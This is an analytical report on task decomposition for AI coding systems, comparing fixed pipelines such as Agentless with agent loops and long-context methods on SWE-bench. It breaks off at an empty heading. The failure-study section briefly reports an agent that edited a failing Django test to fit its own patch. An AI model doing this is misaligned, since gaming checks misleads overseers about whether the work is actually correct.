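# Task properties that prevent software work from being decomposed into tool-sized pieces

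## What counts as a tool-sized piece of software work?

Task decomposition, in software engineering, is the division of a job into parts that separate workers can finish and somebody can then put together. The workers may be people or programs, and now include large language models. Programmers give these models small requests, such as writing a function or explaining an error message, and also whole jobs that run for hours. With a small request, the programmer supplies the input, reads the output and decides what to do next, much as with any other tool. During a long job, the model often chooses the next step itself: it opens a file, runs a command and continues from the result. Engineers disagree about how much software work requires this, and how much could be done as a well-planned series of small calls. The answer affects cost and human control, and it bears on a wider debate over whether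 capable AI can remain tool-like or has to become agent-like.

A *tool-sized piece* is a subtask that meets three conditions. First, someone can write down its input beforehand. Second, one call to a model or program completes it within a preset limit on the call's length or cost. Third, someone can check the output without redoing the whole job.

Converting a function to a new API (the set of commands through which a program uses a library) is normally a tool-sized piece of work. The input is the function's code and a description of the old and new commands, and a model can return the converted function in one reply. If the function has decent tests, running them shows whether it still behaves as before.

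In an invented example, a company runs a program every night that reads the day's payments from a database, writes them to a file in the format its bank requires, and uploads the file. About once a week this export fails, but only in production, with real payments. The same code passes every test on the developers' machines. A single request to stop the failures meets none of the three conditions. Nobody can write down the input, because nobody knows whether the cause lies in the data, the database, the network or some other program that runs at the same hour. A model could return a plausible patch in one reply, but it would be a guess. Checking the patch is also slow. If an unrepaired export has an independent one-in-seven chance of failing each night, it will still run for a whole week without failing about 34% of the time, and it takes 20 nights without a failure to bring that probability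 below 5%.

A job's overall size has surprisingly little to do with whether its pieces are tool-sized. Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* describes how Airbnb moved nearly 3,500 test files from one testing library to another in six weeks. The company had estimated that doing this by hand would take 1.5 years of engineering time. The job was close to repeating "convert this to a new API" thousands of times. Each file went through the same five phases, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* reports that 75% of the files were through in four hours once the team had built loops to retry the failures. Bun, a set of JavaScript tools, is a larger case. Its co-founder Jarred Sumner moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he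 first spent about three hours with a model working out how patterns in one language map to the other, which produced a written porting guide. Anthropic puts the output at a million lines of code in less than two weeks. These are the companies' own figures, and Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he works at Anthropic and used a pre-release model. Neither team planned every call in advance, since Airbnb needed its retries and Anthropic credits what it calls "dynamic workflows". Still, in both projects people could write down a good part of what each piece needed before the conversion began.

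### Four ways to organise the calls

Anything beyond a single model reply needs *scaffolding*, the software around a model that supplies its context, tools, memory and control flow. Many authors now prefer the word "harness". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition of "harness" and notes that some writers use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that executes the run. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven systems, treats the two terms as near-synonyms. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out that SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, uses "harness" in another sense, for the program that runs the evaluation.

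The simplest arrangement is a single call to a language model. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* recommends starting there and says that one call with retrieved documents and a few examples is usually enough for many applications.

In a *fixed workflow*, someone writes the order of the calls, the branches and the stopping rule before the work begins. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), which is based on the source code of thirteen coding systems, gives the example of Agentless, a system for repairing reported software faults. Agentless runs ten scripts in sequence, and files pass only from earlier scripts to later ones. The scripts locate the relevant code, ask a model for independently generated candidate patches (20 by default) and select one by majority vote.

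A programmed loop feeds the results of earlier steps back to the model, up to a set number of tries. It is still technically a fixed workflow, since a programmer wrote the repetition and the limit in advance, but it deserves its own name because later inputs depend on earlier results. Aider, another system in Rombaut's study, contains such a loop. After the model produces an edit, Aider runs the tests and a linter (a program that looks for common mistakes). If either fails, it sends the error output back to the model, up to a preset number of rounds. The edit may change completely from one round to the next, but the steps that follow it stay the same.

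In an *agent loop*, the model repeatedly acts, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it judges the goal met. The code for this can be very short. Barbaste and colleagues describe mini-swe-agent, a research baseline of about 100 lines, with a loop, one tool (the command line) and limits on cost and steps. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compares a research prototype with two much larger products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and OpenCode, and finds that all three use a plain "while" loop in which the model selects the next tool. To tell an agent loop from a programmed loop, one therefore has to look at where the next action comes from, since length and sophistication don't distinguish them. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, a survey of 242 papers, make the same distinction between pipelines whose control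 flow designers set and agents whose control flow emerges as the model responds to feedback.

Real systems often fall on both sides of that line. Eleven of the thirteen systems Rombaut examines combine several kinds of loop. In AutoCodeRover, the program fixes the order of the phases, while the model chooses what to search for within a phase.

An agent loop also differs from *goal-directed iteration*, in which a worker acts repeatedly, choosing each step for its expected contribution to a goal, from options that nobody listed in advance. A person can do this without an agent loop, and an agent loop can run for hours on routine conversions that a short script could have sequenced.

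### Dividing work before it starts and as it proceeds

Agents also work through small calls, so the dispute is about who chooses the next call, and when. Each turn of an agent loop is a bounded request to a model, and most of the resulting actions, such as reading a file or running a test, are about as tool-sized as anything can be. The whole history can be printed as a list of small calls after the job is done, but that doesn't show that anyone could have written the list beforehand.

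Work can also be divided after the task is known but before any results come in. Anthropic describes an arrangement in which one model reads the task, splits it into subtasks and hands them to other model calls. Its reason is that, in coding, the number of files to change and the kind of change in each often depend on the task. A planner that splits the work once and never revises the split is much closer to a fixed workflow than to an agent loop.

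A simple interface can also hide the choices a job involves. Barbaste and colleagues report that some systems now offer a complete agent behind the same interface as an ordinary model, so a caller sends one request and gets one answer. Such a call may well have a spending limit, but the job is still not tool-sized in the sense used here, because the agent is making choices behind the interface.

The payments export shows how much of a job can be ready in advance. On the first morning an engineer could write all of these requests:

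- Tabulate the start time, number of payments and error message for the last ten failed runs and ten successful ones.
- List every change to the export code since the failures began.
- Add log entries that record how long each stage takes.
- Write tests that feed the export odd records, such as a payment with an empty name.

Two other requests are just as small, but their inputs do not exist yet. "Write a test that reproduces the failure" requires knowing the conditions of the failure, and "repair the code" requires knowing the cause. The steps between the first morning's requests and the repair are harder to script. Suppose the table shows that the failed runs all took unusually long. The engineer might then check what else was using the database at that hour, and use the answer to decide what to examine next. A long enough checklist could have contained every one of those steps, and for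 some jobs it may even be practical to write and run one.

### Two older accounts of division

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways to divide a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The conventional division follows the flowchart, with separate modules for input, rotation, sorting and output that share tables in memory. Parnas's alternative starts from the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and gives each one to a module that hides it from the rest. For example, only one module contains the details of how lines are stored, so a change to the storage method affects that module alone, while in the flowchart version it affects every module. Both divisions could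 produce the same running program.

For Parnas a module was an assignment of responsibility, so his argument concerns the division of labour as much as the division of code. A failed attempt to divide a job therefore does not prove the job indivisible, because someone may have divided it in the wrong place. But his method requires the designer to know at the outset which decisions are difficult or likely to change. Hiding those decisions also helps the people who build and alter a program more than it helps someone tracing a fault across modules. If an export fails because of how another module locks the database, the engineer has to examine the locking details that the design hid.

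In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) supplies the other idea, the *nearly decomposable* system, in which the links between subsystems are weak but not negligible. He gives the example of a building with good insulation between rooms and poor partitions between the cubicles inside each room. Temperatures even out within a room in hours and across the building in days, so one thermometer per room is eventually enough. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. A worker on one part of a nearly decomposable software system could therefore manage with a short summary of the other parts, which is roughly what a tool-sized piece requires of its input.

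Simon also gave two examples of how much intermediate results matter. In the first, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, while the other has to start again from single parts whenever the telephone rings. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimated that the second watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch. The second example is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Blind search takes about fifty billion billion tries on average. If a faint click marks the correct setting of each dial, about 500 tries are enough, because each dial can be checked separately. Opening the safe then needs no judgement, and a programmed loop can do it by turning each dial until it clicks.

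### Six candidate properties and a way to sort them

Six task properties may prevent people from dividing a job into tool-sized pieces in advance. The payments export could have all six.

| Property | How it could appear in the payments export | What one might supply instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state: facts that bear on the task and are not in the worker's input | Other programs were using the live database when the export failed | A full record of the system at that moment |
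| Need for experiments | Only a trial run shows whether a slow network causes the failure | A script that runs a list of trials |
| Long dependency chains | The repair needs the cause, and finding the cause needs the right log entries | A cheap check after every link |
| Knowledge that is hard to hand over | One engineer remembers why the file format has an odd exception | Written notes, or the engineer's answers |
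| Irreversible side effects | A trial run could send the bank the same payments twice | A test copy of the bank's server |
| Changing requirements | The bank announces a new format halfway through | A script that reruns the plan with the new format |

The *substitution test* builds on the idea in the right-hand column. The test is this report's own and is not established in the literature. To apply it to a difficulty, we supply something the worker lacked and check whether the difficulty remains. The four things to supply are fuller context, easy checks and undo, a programmed loop, and a person who picks the next step while models and programs still do each step as a bounded call.

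If fuller context, or easy checks and undo, removes the difficulty, it was a *limit of scaffolding*: the surrounding software had not given the worker what it needed. If only a programmed loop removes it, the task *needs a loop*, but nobody has to make choices within that loop. If the difficulty persists until a person picks the steps, the task *needs goal-directed choice*. Users of Aider already make such choices. Its model has no tools to call, so the user selects the files and runs the searches, and Rombaut remarks that a wrong choice of file then counts as the user's error. A task that needs goal-directed choice therefore may not need a machine to do the choosing. If the job fails even when a competent person chooses the steps, the trouble probably lies in what the model can do within a single step.

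In this test, "fuller context" can include only what someone could have gathered without already knowing the answer. Otherwise, every diagnosis would become tool-sized once someone put the cause of the fault into the prompt. Where nobody has run the comparison, the test is only a thought experiment and its results are judgements.

Verdicts of *limit of scaffolding* are the most likely to become outdated. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that updating the harness can fundamentally change an agent's behaviour without any change to the model. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) expects harnesses to get simpler as models improve, because models will do natively what once required scaffolding. The case for a loop is more durable when the missing information does not exist until somebody acts. A better model may correctly guess why the export failed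 more often, but it cannot read a log entry that the program has not yet written.

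## How much software repair can a fixed sequence of model calls do?

Researchers have compared fixed workflows with agents mostly on one kind of software work, the repair of reported faults. For several years, nearly all of these comparisons used tasks from SWE-bench, which come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. In each task, the system under test receives an *issue*, a written report of a fault or sometimes a request for a feature, and a copy of the project's code from before the issue was resolved. It has to return a *patch*, a set of changes to the code.

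A patch succeeds if it passes two groups of tests that the system never sees. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second group, called regression tests, already passes and must still pass, which guards against damage elsewhere in the code. The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks, but many studies use SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300, or SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

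Scores on Verified are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons why the company stopped reporting them that February. The first was problems with the tests. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch fails if it uses another name. The audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The second reason was contamination. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had evidently been trained on some of the answers, and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce one fix, with its line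 numbers, from little more than the task's identifier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Comparing two systems that use the same model on the same tasks can still be informative, because both are scored with the same bad tests. The comparison is much less useful for estimating how often either system would repair a fault it had never encountered.

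### How Agentless divides a repair

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *AGENTLESS*, asked whether this work needed an agent at all. They built a fixed workflow to find out.

The workflow begins by searching for the place to edit, in three steps. In the first step, the model receives the issue and a tree of the project's file names, without any code, and lists the files most likely to need changes. To produce a second list, the model rules out irrelevant folders, and a program ranks the remaining code by its similarity to the issue, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The workflow combines the two lists and keeps three files.

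In the second step, the model sees a skeleton of those files, with the headings of classes and functions but not their contents, and picks which classes and functions to read. In the third, it reads the chosen code in full and names the exact lines or functions to edit. The workflow runs this third step four times with some randomness, producing four separate sets of edit locations.

This narrows the code from about 3,400 lines to 700 and then to roughly 200 per set. Each step can lose the correct location. On SWE-bench Lite, the files kept after the first step included everything the developers had edited for 82% of the issues. The code kept after the second step included the correct location for 58%, and each of the four final sets included it for about half. Showing the model complete files in the second step cost seven times as much and kept the correct location slightly less often (54%),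 at least with the models of 2024.

In the repair step that follows, the model receives the code at each of four sets of locations, with ten lines of context on either side, and writes ten patches per set. This produces 40 candidate patches per issue, twice the default that Rombaut later found in the source code.

The workflow then has to choose one candidate patch without access to the benchmark's tests, so the model writes 40 scripts meant to reproduce the fault. The workflow runs each script on the unrepaired code, discards any that fail to show the fault, and keeps the most common of the rest. It also runs the project's existing tests and has the model identify which of the passing ones a correct fix might break. The other passing tests serve as regression tests. The workflow keeps the patches with the fewest regression failures and narrows these to the ones that pass the reproduction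 test, if any do. Finally, it strips out comments and formatting differences and submits the most common patch.

The reproduction tests were not very good. Agentless produced one for 213 of the 300 issues, but only 94 of them passed when the developers' own fix was applied. Jiang and colleagues point out in their survey that a script that fails on the old code may be failing for a reason other than the reported one. Even so, these tests helped more than anything else in the selection stage. Voting alone solved 77 issues, adding regression tests raised that to 81, and adding reproduction tests raised it to 96.

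Agentless's final score was therefore 96 of 300 issues, or 32.00%, at an average cost of $0.70 per issue with OpenAI's GPT-4o. SWE-agent, an agent with its own set of commands for reading and editing files, solved 55 with the same model at $2.53 per issue. Among the other open-source agents, the second version of AutoCodeRover came closest, with 92. Moatless, also open-source, cost $0.14 per issue but solved only 74. On Verified, Agentless solved 38.8% and SWE-agent 23.2%, both with GPT-4o.

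Eight closed-source products did better than Agentless on Lite, and the best reached 43.0%. Their makers released patches, but most didn't release a record of the steps behind them, so outsiders can't tell how much an agent loop contributed. At least one, Isoform, was built on an earlier version of Agentless.

Some issues were easy to divide because the person who reported them had already done part of the work. Xia and colleagues read all 300 and found that 4.3% contained the exact patch and another 9.7% spelled out the steps to the solution. About half named the file that needed editing. Agentless solved 33.7% of the 249 issues left after they removed those that gave away the patch, misled the reader or lacked essential information, so the removed issues had not inflated its score. Clues to the fault's location mattered more, since Agentless did about as well as the closed-source agents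 on issues that gave such a clue but worse than them on issues that gave none.

Agentless only partly meets the conditions for tool-sized pieces. Every call is bounded, but nobody could write the inputs to the later calls beforehand, so Xia and colleagues wrote a script that assembles each input from earlier outputs. The workflow also has no easy way to check its choice of files, since a wrong choice shows up only when the patches built on it fail, and perhaps not even then. It makes up for this by trying several locations and many patches.

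### Where pipelines and agents fail

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, compared the Agentless pipeline with two agents, all using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took the results from official submissions to Verified rather than rerunning the systems. OpenHands, an open-source agent, solved 53.0% of the 500 issues, Agentless 50.8%, and Anthropic's own agent, Tools + Claude, 49.0%. The gap between the two agents was larger than the gap between either agent and Agentless.

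The overlap between the systems is more informative than the totals. The study's counts imply that all three solved the same 171 issues, that both agents solved 34 that Agentless missed, and that Agentless solved 30 that both agents missed. The 34, about 7% of the benchmark, are the obvious place to look for faults that need an agent loop. Because each system had one submission, luck probably accounts for some of the 34 and some of the 30.

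When the developers' own fix had changed a single file, all three systems solved between 55% and 58% of issues. When it had changed several, OpenHands solved 25.3%, Agentless 18.3% and Tools + Claude 11.3%. The Agentless pipeline beat the Tools + Claude agent on these multi-file issues, but only 6 of its 497 patches changed more than one file. It passed the tests on 13 of the multi-file issues, and in 12 of those cases it edited one file. Liu and colleagues caution that such minimal edits may be less general or harder to maintain than the developers' fixes.

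To find out why the systems failed, annotators read the logs for 150 issues, sampled from the 329 that at least one system had not solved. They identified 342 failures and sorted them into nine categories under three phases:

- **Finding the location.** The system followed misleading advice in the issue, or matched keywords and error messages without tracing the cause.
- **Writing the repair.** It chose a poor strategy, made a mistake in the code, repaired only part of the problem, or copied a wrong solution from the issue.
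- **Testing and revising.** It failed to reproduce the fault or misread the result, went round in circles, or lost track of its goal.

Of the issues that Agentless failed to fix, 51.3% involved an error in finding the code to change. Errors in testing and revising occurred in 49.1% of OpenHands' failed issues and 51.7% of those for Tools + Claude. This difference is partly due to design, because Agentless never revises a patch after seeing a result and so has no testing and revising phase.

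Still, the agents' errors show the drawbacks an open-ended loop can have. When one agent's patch to Django, a web framework, failed a test, the agent changed the test to fit the patch. OpenHands reached 80% of its successes within 25 rounds of action and result, but took 54 rounds to reach 80% of its failures. The annotators attributed about 65% of failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the test environment. Flawed reasoning can spoil a single bounded call just as easily as a step in a loop, so most of these failures are weak evidence about whether the work could be divided.

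### Newer models and smaller agents

Much of the later improvement in agents came from the models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that the 100-line mini-SWE-agent's score on Verified rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. With older models, pipelines often scored higher than agents. Among the GPT-4o systems in the same survey, Agentless had the highest score and SWE-agent the lowest. Among those using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores ranged from 33.6% for SWE-agent to 53.6% for PatchPilot, which Jiang and colleagues' survey classes as a pipeline. Teams reported these scores for their own systems, so small differences mean little.

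Elaborate scaffolding around an agent loop now seems to add little. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark based on software for running AI models in production, compares mini-SWE-agent with the harnesses specific to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. With both models, mini-SWE-agent solved more tasks on average and cost less, but took longer. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and OpenHands performed about equally on operating-system kernel crashes when all three used Gemini 3 Pro with no spending limit. These comparisons show how simple an agent can be, but neither includes a fixed workflow.

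*PhoenixRepair* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares Agentless with a range of agents on Verified, using five recent models and holding the model constant in each comparison. The table gives the percentage of issues solved by Agentless, three of the agents and the team's own system, also called PhoenixRepair.

| Model | Agentless | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | PhoenixRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
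| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.0 | 57.2 | 55.4 | 61.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen-Coder-Plus | 63.8 | 60.6 | 59.8 | 65.4 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.0 | 69.4 | 74.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.6 | 60.2 | 64.8 | 65.6 | 69.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 69.6 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 76.0 |

A workflow designed in 2024 beat OpenHands with all five models and mini-SWE-agent with three. SWE-agent beat the workflow with all five, by 8 to 15 issues out of 500. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size with one model, but it is a less likely explanation when all five gaps favor SWE-agent. The five results are not independent, though, because they come from the same 500 issues.

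Contamination may have favoured Agentless here, because a model that remembers the answer has less need to search. Agentless first asks the model to pick files from a list of names, and the survey by Jiang and colleagues cites evidence that recent models can sometimes name the faulty file from the issue alone.

The PhoenixRepair paper attributes Agentless's lower scores to its inability to change strategy after seeing the results of running code. PhoenixRepair can change strategy, but much of its sequence of steps is also fixed. It proposes up to five places to edit (with extra candidates for difficult issues), has an agent write a patch at each, keeps the better half and repeats until one place remains. The paper's motivating example is a Django issue on which five parallel runs of an agent all edited the same wrong file, but the agent wrote a correct patch once the researchers confined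 it to the right location. So part of PhoenixRepair's gain of 3.8 to 5.0 points over SWE-agent seems to come from restricting the agent's choice of where to edit. With DeepSeek-V3.2, PhoenixRepair cost 1.85 times as much per issue as SWE-agent.

*OmniCode* (2026) reports a clearer win for an agent on a wider range of work, including writing tests and responding to code reviews. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, SWE-agent beat Aider across most languages and task types. Aider is the benchmark's example of a pipeline, but the result is hard to generalise to other pipelines because Aider normally relies on its user to select files and lacks the repeated sampling and voting that make Agentless effective.

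### What could explain an agent's lead?

If a pipeline solves an issue, the repair could be divided into steps beforehand, at least well enough to pass the tests. But a pipeline can also fail on a repair that could be divided. On SWE-bench Lite, Agentless had a correct patch among its 40 candidates for 126 issues but submitted a correct one for only 96. A better selection rule could solve the other 30 without an agent. When an agent solves an issue that a pipeline missed, the task may have needed an agent loop, but the model's training or a larger budget could also explain the success.

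Training is a serious alternative explanation. According to Jiang and colleagues' survey, developers typically fine-tune models for this work on records from a single scaffold, and the models then transfer poorly to other scaffolds. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) takes two models fine-tuned for SWE-agent and tests them on a different job, writing methods for Django, with and without the agent loop. The smaller model scored 24.5 with a loop of up to ten steps and 5.9 without one. The larger model scored 39.6 with the same loop and 66.6 without it, and raising the limit to 75 steps brought its score with the loop up to 63.5. Someone who tested only one of the models might conclude either that the job requires an agent or that agents are harmful, depending on which model they chose.

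Developers can also train a model on the stages of a pipeline. The survey describes methods that teach a model to find files, functions and lines and to write edits, with separate feedback for each stage. Kimi-Dev, a coding model, uses such training to prepare for agent work, and the PhoenixRepair paper by Jiang and colleagues describes it as a way to produce agents that generalise better. If skills learned on fixed stages carry over to agent work, then agents and pipelines rely on much the same abilities within each step, and the difference is that an agent also chooses the next step.

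The effect of budget is just as hard to isolate. A pipeline limits the number of calls at each stage, while an agent's costs grow as it rereads a lengthening history. The PhoenixRepair cost figures don't include Agentless, so we don't know whether SWE-agent solved its extra 8 to 15 issues by spending more. Extra attempts can also raise the number of issues solved. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five systems that all use GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite. Together they solved 184 issues, of which the best system solved 147 and all five solved 52. The paper treats the 37 issues that the best system missed as evidence for better scaffolding, but five attempts will usually solve more issues than one attempt, even if the systems are equally good. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a second model reviewed OpenHands's plans, and the pair solved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had previously failed. The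 extra attempt may explain this result too, since the study doesn't report how many OpenHands would have solved on a plain second try with the same model.

To separate these explanations, researchers could take one base model and train two versions of it with equal effort, one on pipeline stages and the other on agent loops. Each version would attempt the same issues both in a pipeline and in an agent loop, several times at each of several matched spending limits. The issues would have to be newer than the model's training data. If the agent's lead appeared only in the version trained on agent loops, training would be the likely cause. If the lead disappeared once the pipeline had the same budget, for instance to generate more candidate patches, the cause would be the budget. If the lead remained with both versions and at equal budgets, on the same issues each time, that would be good evidence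 that those issues are hard to divide in advance.

Such an experiment could include a third arrangement, in which a programmed loop sends the output of failed tests back to Agentless's repair step. If that closed the gap, the remaining issues would need only a loop. The best issues to start with would be those that give no clue to the fault's location, since Xia and colleagues found that the closed-source agents outperformed Agentless on them.

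## When does hidden state force work to proceed step by step?

Agentless uses its early calls to find code that is already on the disk. The engineer repairing the payments export has a harder problem, because nobody has written down some of the facts she needs. Both are cases of hidden state. It helps to sort hidden facts by what someone has to do to see them.

- **Recorded state** is in a file, log or database that the worker hasn't read yet. For the payments export, this includes the source code, the history of changes to it and the error messages from earlier failures.
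- **Run-time state** appears only when somebody runs or queries the system. Nobody can look up how long the export waits for the database, or how the bank's server answers an odd record, until the export runs or someone asks the server.
- **Changing state** alters by itself while the work goes on. Other programs lock and release database tables all night, so an engineer who looks at nine in the morning won't find the lock that stopped the export at two.

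Logging turns run-time state into recorded state. If the engineer adds a log entry for every database lock, she can read about the night's locks the next morning. But she has to decide what to log before the failure happens. The failure happens about once a week, so if she logs the wrong thing, she has to wait about another week to try again.

### Plans with and without branches

Researchers in AI and operations research model this kind of work as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The system is in one of several possible states, but the worker cannot directly see which one. Each action may change the state and returns an observation that is more likely in some states than in others. The worker keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and uses it to pick the actions with the best expected result.

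The engineer updates her belief after each observation. Suppose she gives a database lock a 50% chance of being the cause, an odd payment record 30% and a slow network 20%. She then finds that the last failed run took unusually long. She estimates that a failed run would be slow 90% of the time if the cause were a lock or a slow network, and only 10% of the time if it were an odd record. She multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a slow run under that cause, which gives 0.45, 0.03 and 0.18. She then divides each product by their sum, 0.66, to get updated probabilities of 68% for the lock, 5% for the odd record and 27% for the network.

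Someone who has to write the whole plan in advance can deal with this uncertainty in two ways. The first is a *conformant plan*, a single list of actions that works in every state the planner considers possible. Before every run, the engineer could restart the database, remove odd records and switch to a backup network connection. The export will work if the problem is one of her three suspected causes, and she never has to learn which. But the plan is wasteful, and it fails if the cause is something she didn't think of.

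A *contingent plan* has branches: if the failed runs were slow, look for locks; if they were fast, look at the records. Such plans grow quickly with each added check. If an engineer makes six checks in a row and each has five possible results, a complete plan has 15,625 endings, and its writer has to choose the next check in advance at 3,906 points. An engineer who decides as she goes makes only six of those choices. Five results per check is a low estimate, since an error message can contain almost any text.

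Many of these branches can often be merged. A search for one setting through fifty files could end in any of them, but it needs only one rule, to keep opening the next file until the setting turns up. A fixed workflow can also leave the details of a branch to a model. Aider's programmer didn't have to list the error messages that a failed test might produce, because one instruction to the model covers them all. The size of the tree is therefore an obstacle only where different observations call for different kinds of next step and nobody can state a short rule for choosing between them.

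### A test of planning before any observation

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) had a model plan every step before it saw any results. The model writes a list of tool calls, with a placeholder for each result that a later step will need. One step might search Wikipedia for a person and store the page as the first piece of evidence, and the next might extract the person's age from it. Other programs and model calls then carry out the list, and a final model call uses the plan and evidence to write the answer. The paper compared this method with an agent loop called ReAct, using GPT-3.5 and the same tools for both.

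On six public sets of questions, planning in advance used 64% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write and providers charge for) and gave more correct answers on every set. The paper's text reports an average gain of 4.4 percentage points, but the scores in its results table give 2.6. After a poor search result, ReAct often switched back and forth between two tools until it reached the model's token limit. In a sample of 100 failures for each method, 18 of ReAct's had hit that limit, which was 4,096 tokens, and none of ReWOO's had. Current models have much higher limits, so the accuracy gain may not hold for them.

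Most of the questions were also a weak test of hidden state. On three of the six sets, GPT-3.5 did better without tools than with either method, so it evidently knew many of the answers already or could work them out unaided. When Xu and colleagues made every tool return "No evidence found", ReAct's accuracy on one set fell from 40.8% to zero and ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. The same model had scored 37.8% on that set when asked directly, without tools.

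The limits that the ReWOO paper discusses are more relevant to software. In one household task, the worker has to find a vase in a room with 27 pieces of furniture and put it in the safe. A planner who can't look first has to include a search of every place the vase could be, so the plan has as many steps as a worker who looks along the way would need in the worst case. Such a plan is long but not difficult to write, and a loop that stops at the first vase removes most of the unnecessary steps. ReWOO's plans failed in a way that is harder to fix when they relied on a fact that the source didn't contain. When a Wikipedia page didn't give a person's age, for example, the next step had no input, and the plan had no branch for that case.

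### Putting the whole repository into the prompt

If the missing facts are all recorded, one can try to give the worker everything at the start. *Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) did this with the repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It argues that agent designers usually assume partial observability, which is right for a robot in an unfamiliar building but wrong for these tasks, because the system under test receives the complete repository before it begins. On this view, exploring with search commands compensates for a model's inability to read everything at once. A model with a long enough context window (the amount of text it can take in during one call) could explore the repository within the prompt.

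The two-million-token window of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was still too short for most of the tasks. Jiang and colleagues cite an estimate that 98% of GitHub repositories fit into it, but SWE-bench draws on large, well-known projects, and only 21.2% of the 500 tasks fit. The researchers therefore compressed the repositories by removing test files, files in other programming languages, comments and documentation, which raised the share that fit to 85.0%. For the remaining tasks, a model ranked the files by relevance, using only the issue and the directory structure, and a program added files in that order until the window was full. The resulting prompts included the files that needed editing for 98.8% of the tasks. None of this required knowing the answer, so it counts as fuller context under the substitution test.

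The model then received the code and the issue in one prompt, with instructions to restate the relevant code, reason about the fault and write a patch. In a two-stage version, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose six files and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the patch. Claude has a shorter context window but was better at programming. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by these methods, by Agentless and by CodeAct, the agent loop in OpenHands.

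| Model that wrote the patch | Long-context method | Agentless | CodeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0 (one stage) | 32.0 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8 (one stage) | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.6 (two stages) | 45.2 | 58.0 |

With both Gemini models, a model that took no actions beat an agent that could search, edit and run code. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, because the long-context method and Agentless each produced eight patches per task and submitted one, while CodeAct's score comes from single attempts. Scaffolding also transfers badly between models. For example, Agentless solved only 11.0% with Gemini 1.5 Pro until the researchers adapted it, and they did not report adapting CodeAct. With Claude, CodeAct led by 9.4 points, perhaps because it could run code or because Claude was better trained for agent work.

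The long-context method also ran some code. Jiang and colleagues chose among the eight patches using Agentless's selection procedure, which includes running tests. Test results are run-time state, so the headline scores do not measure what reading alone can achieve. Without this selection, on a random sample of 100 of the tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 51%, so the tests seem to have made little difference for the better model.

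A model may also fail to use a fact that is in its prompt. With prompts of a million tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% of tasks when the relevant files came first and 26% when they came last. Removing comments and documentation raised its score by five points, even though they might have contained useful hints. Reading everything cost $2.60 per task, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. Reusing the stored repository between tasks would reduce the $2.60 to an estimated $0.73.

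For recorded state, the need to search step by step seems to be a limit of scaffolding, at least in repositories of this size. An agent loop may still be a cheaper way to find the right file, and a company with hundreds of millions of tokens of code can't fit it all in a context window. But these are limits of cost and capacity, both of which have been changing quickly. We can't infer anything from this result about facts that were never in the repository. SWE-bench is poorly suited to studying those, because its designers chose faults that a set of tests can reproduce on demand.

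### A search that was harder for people than for a model

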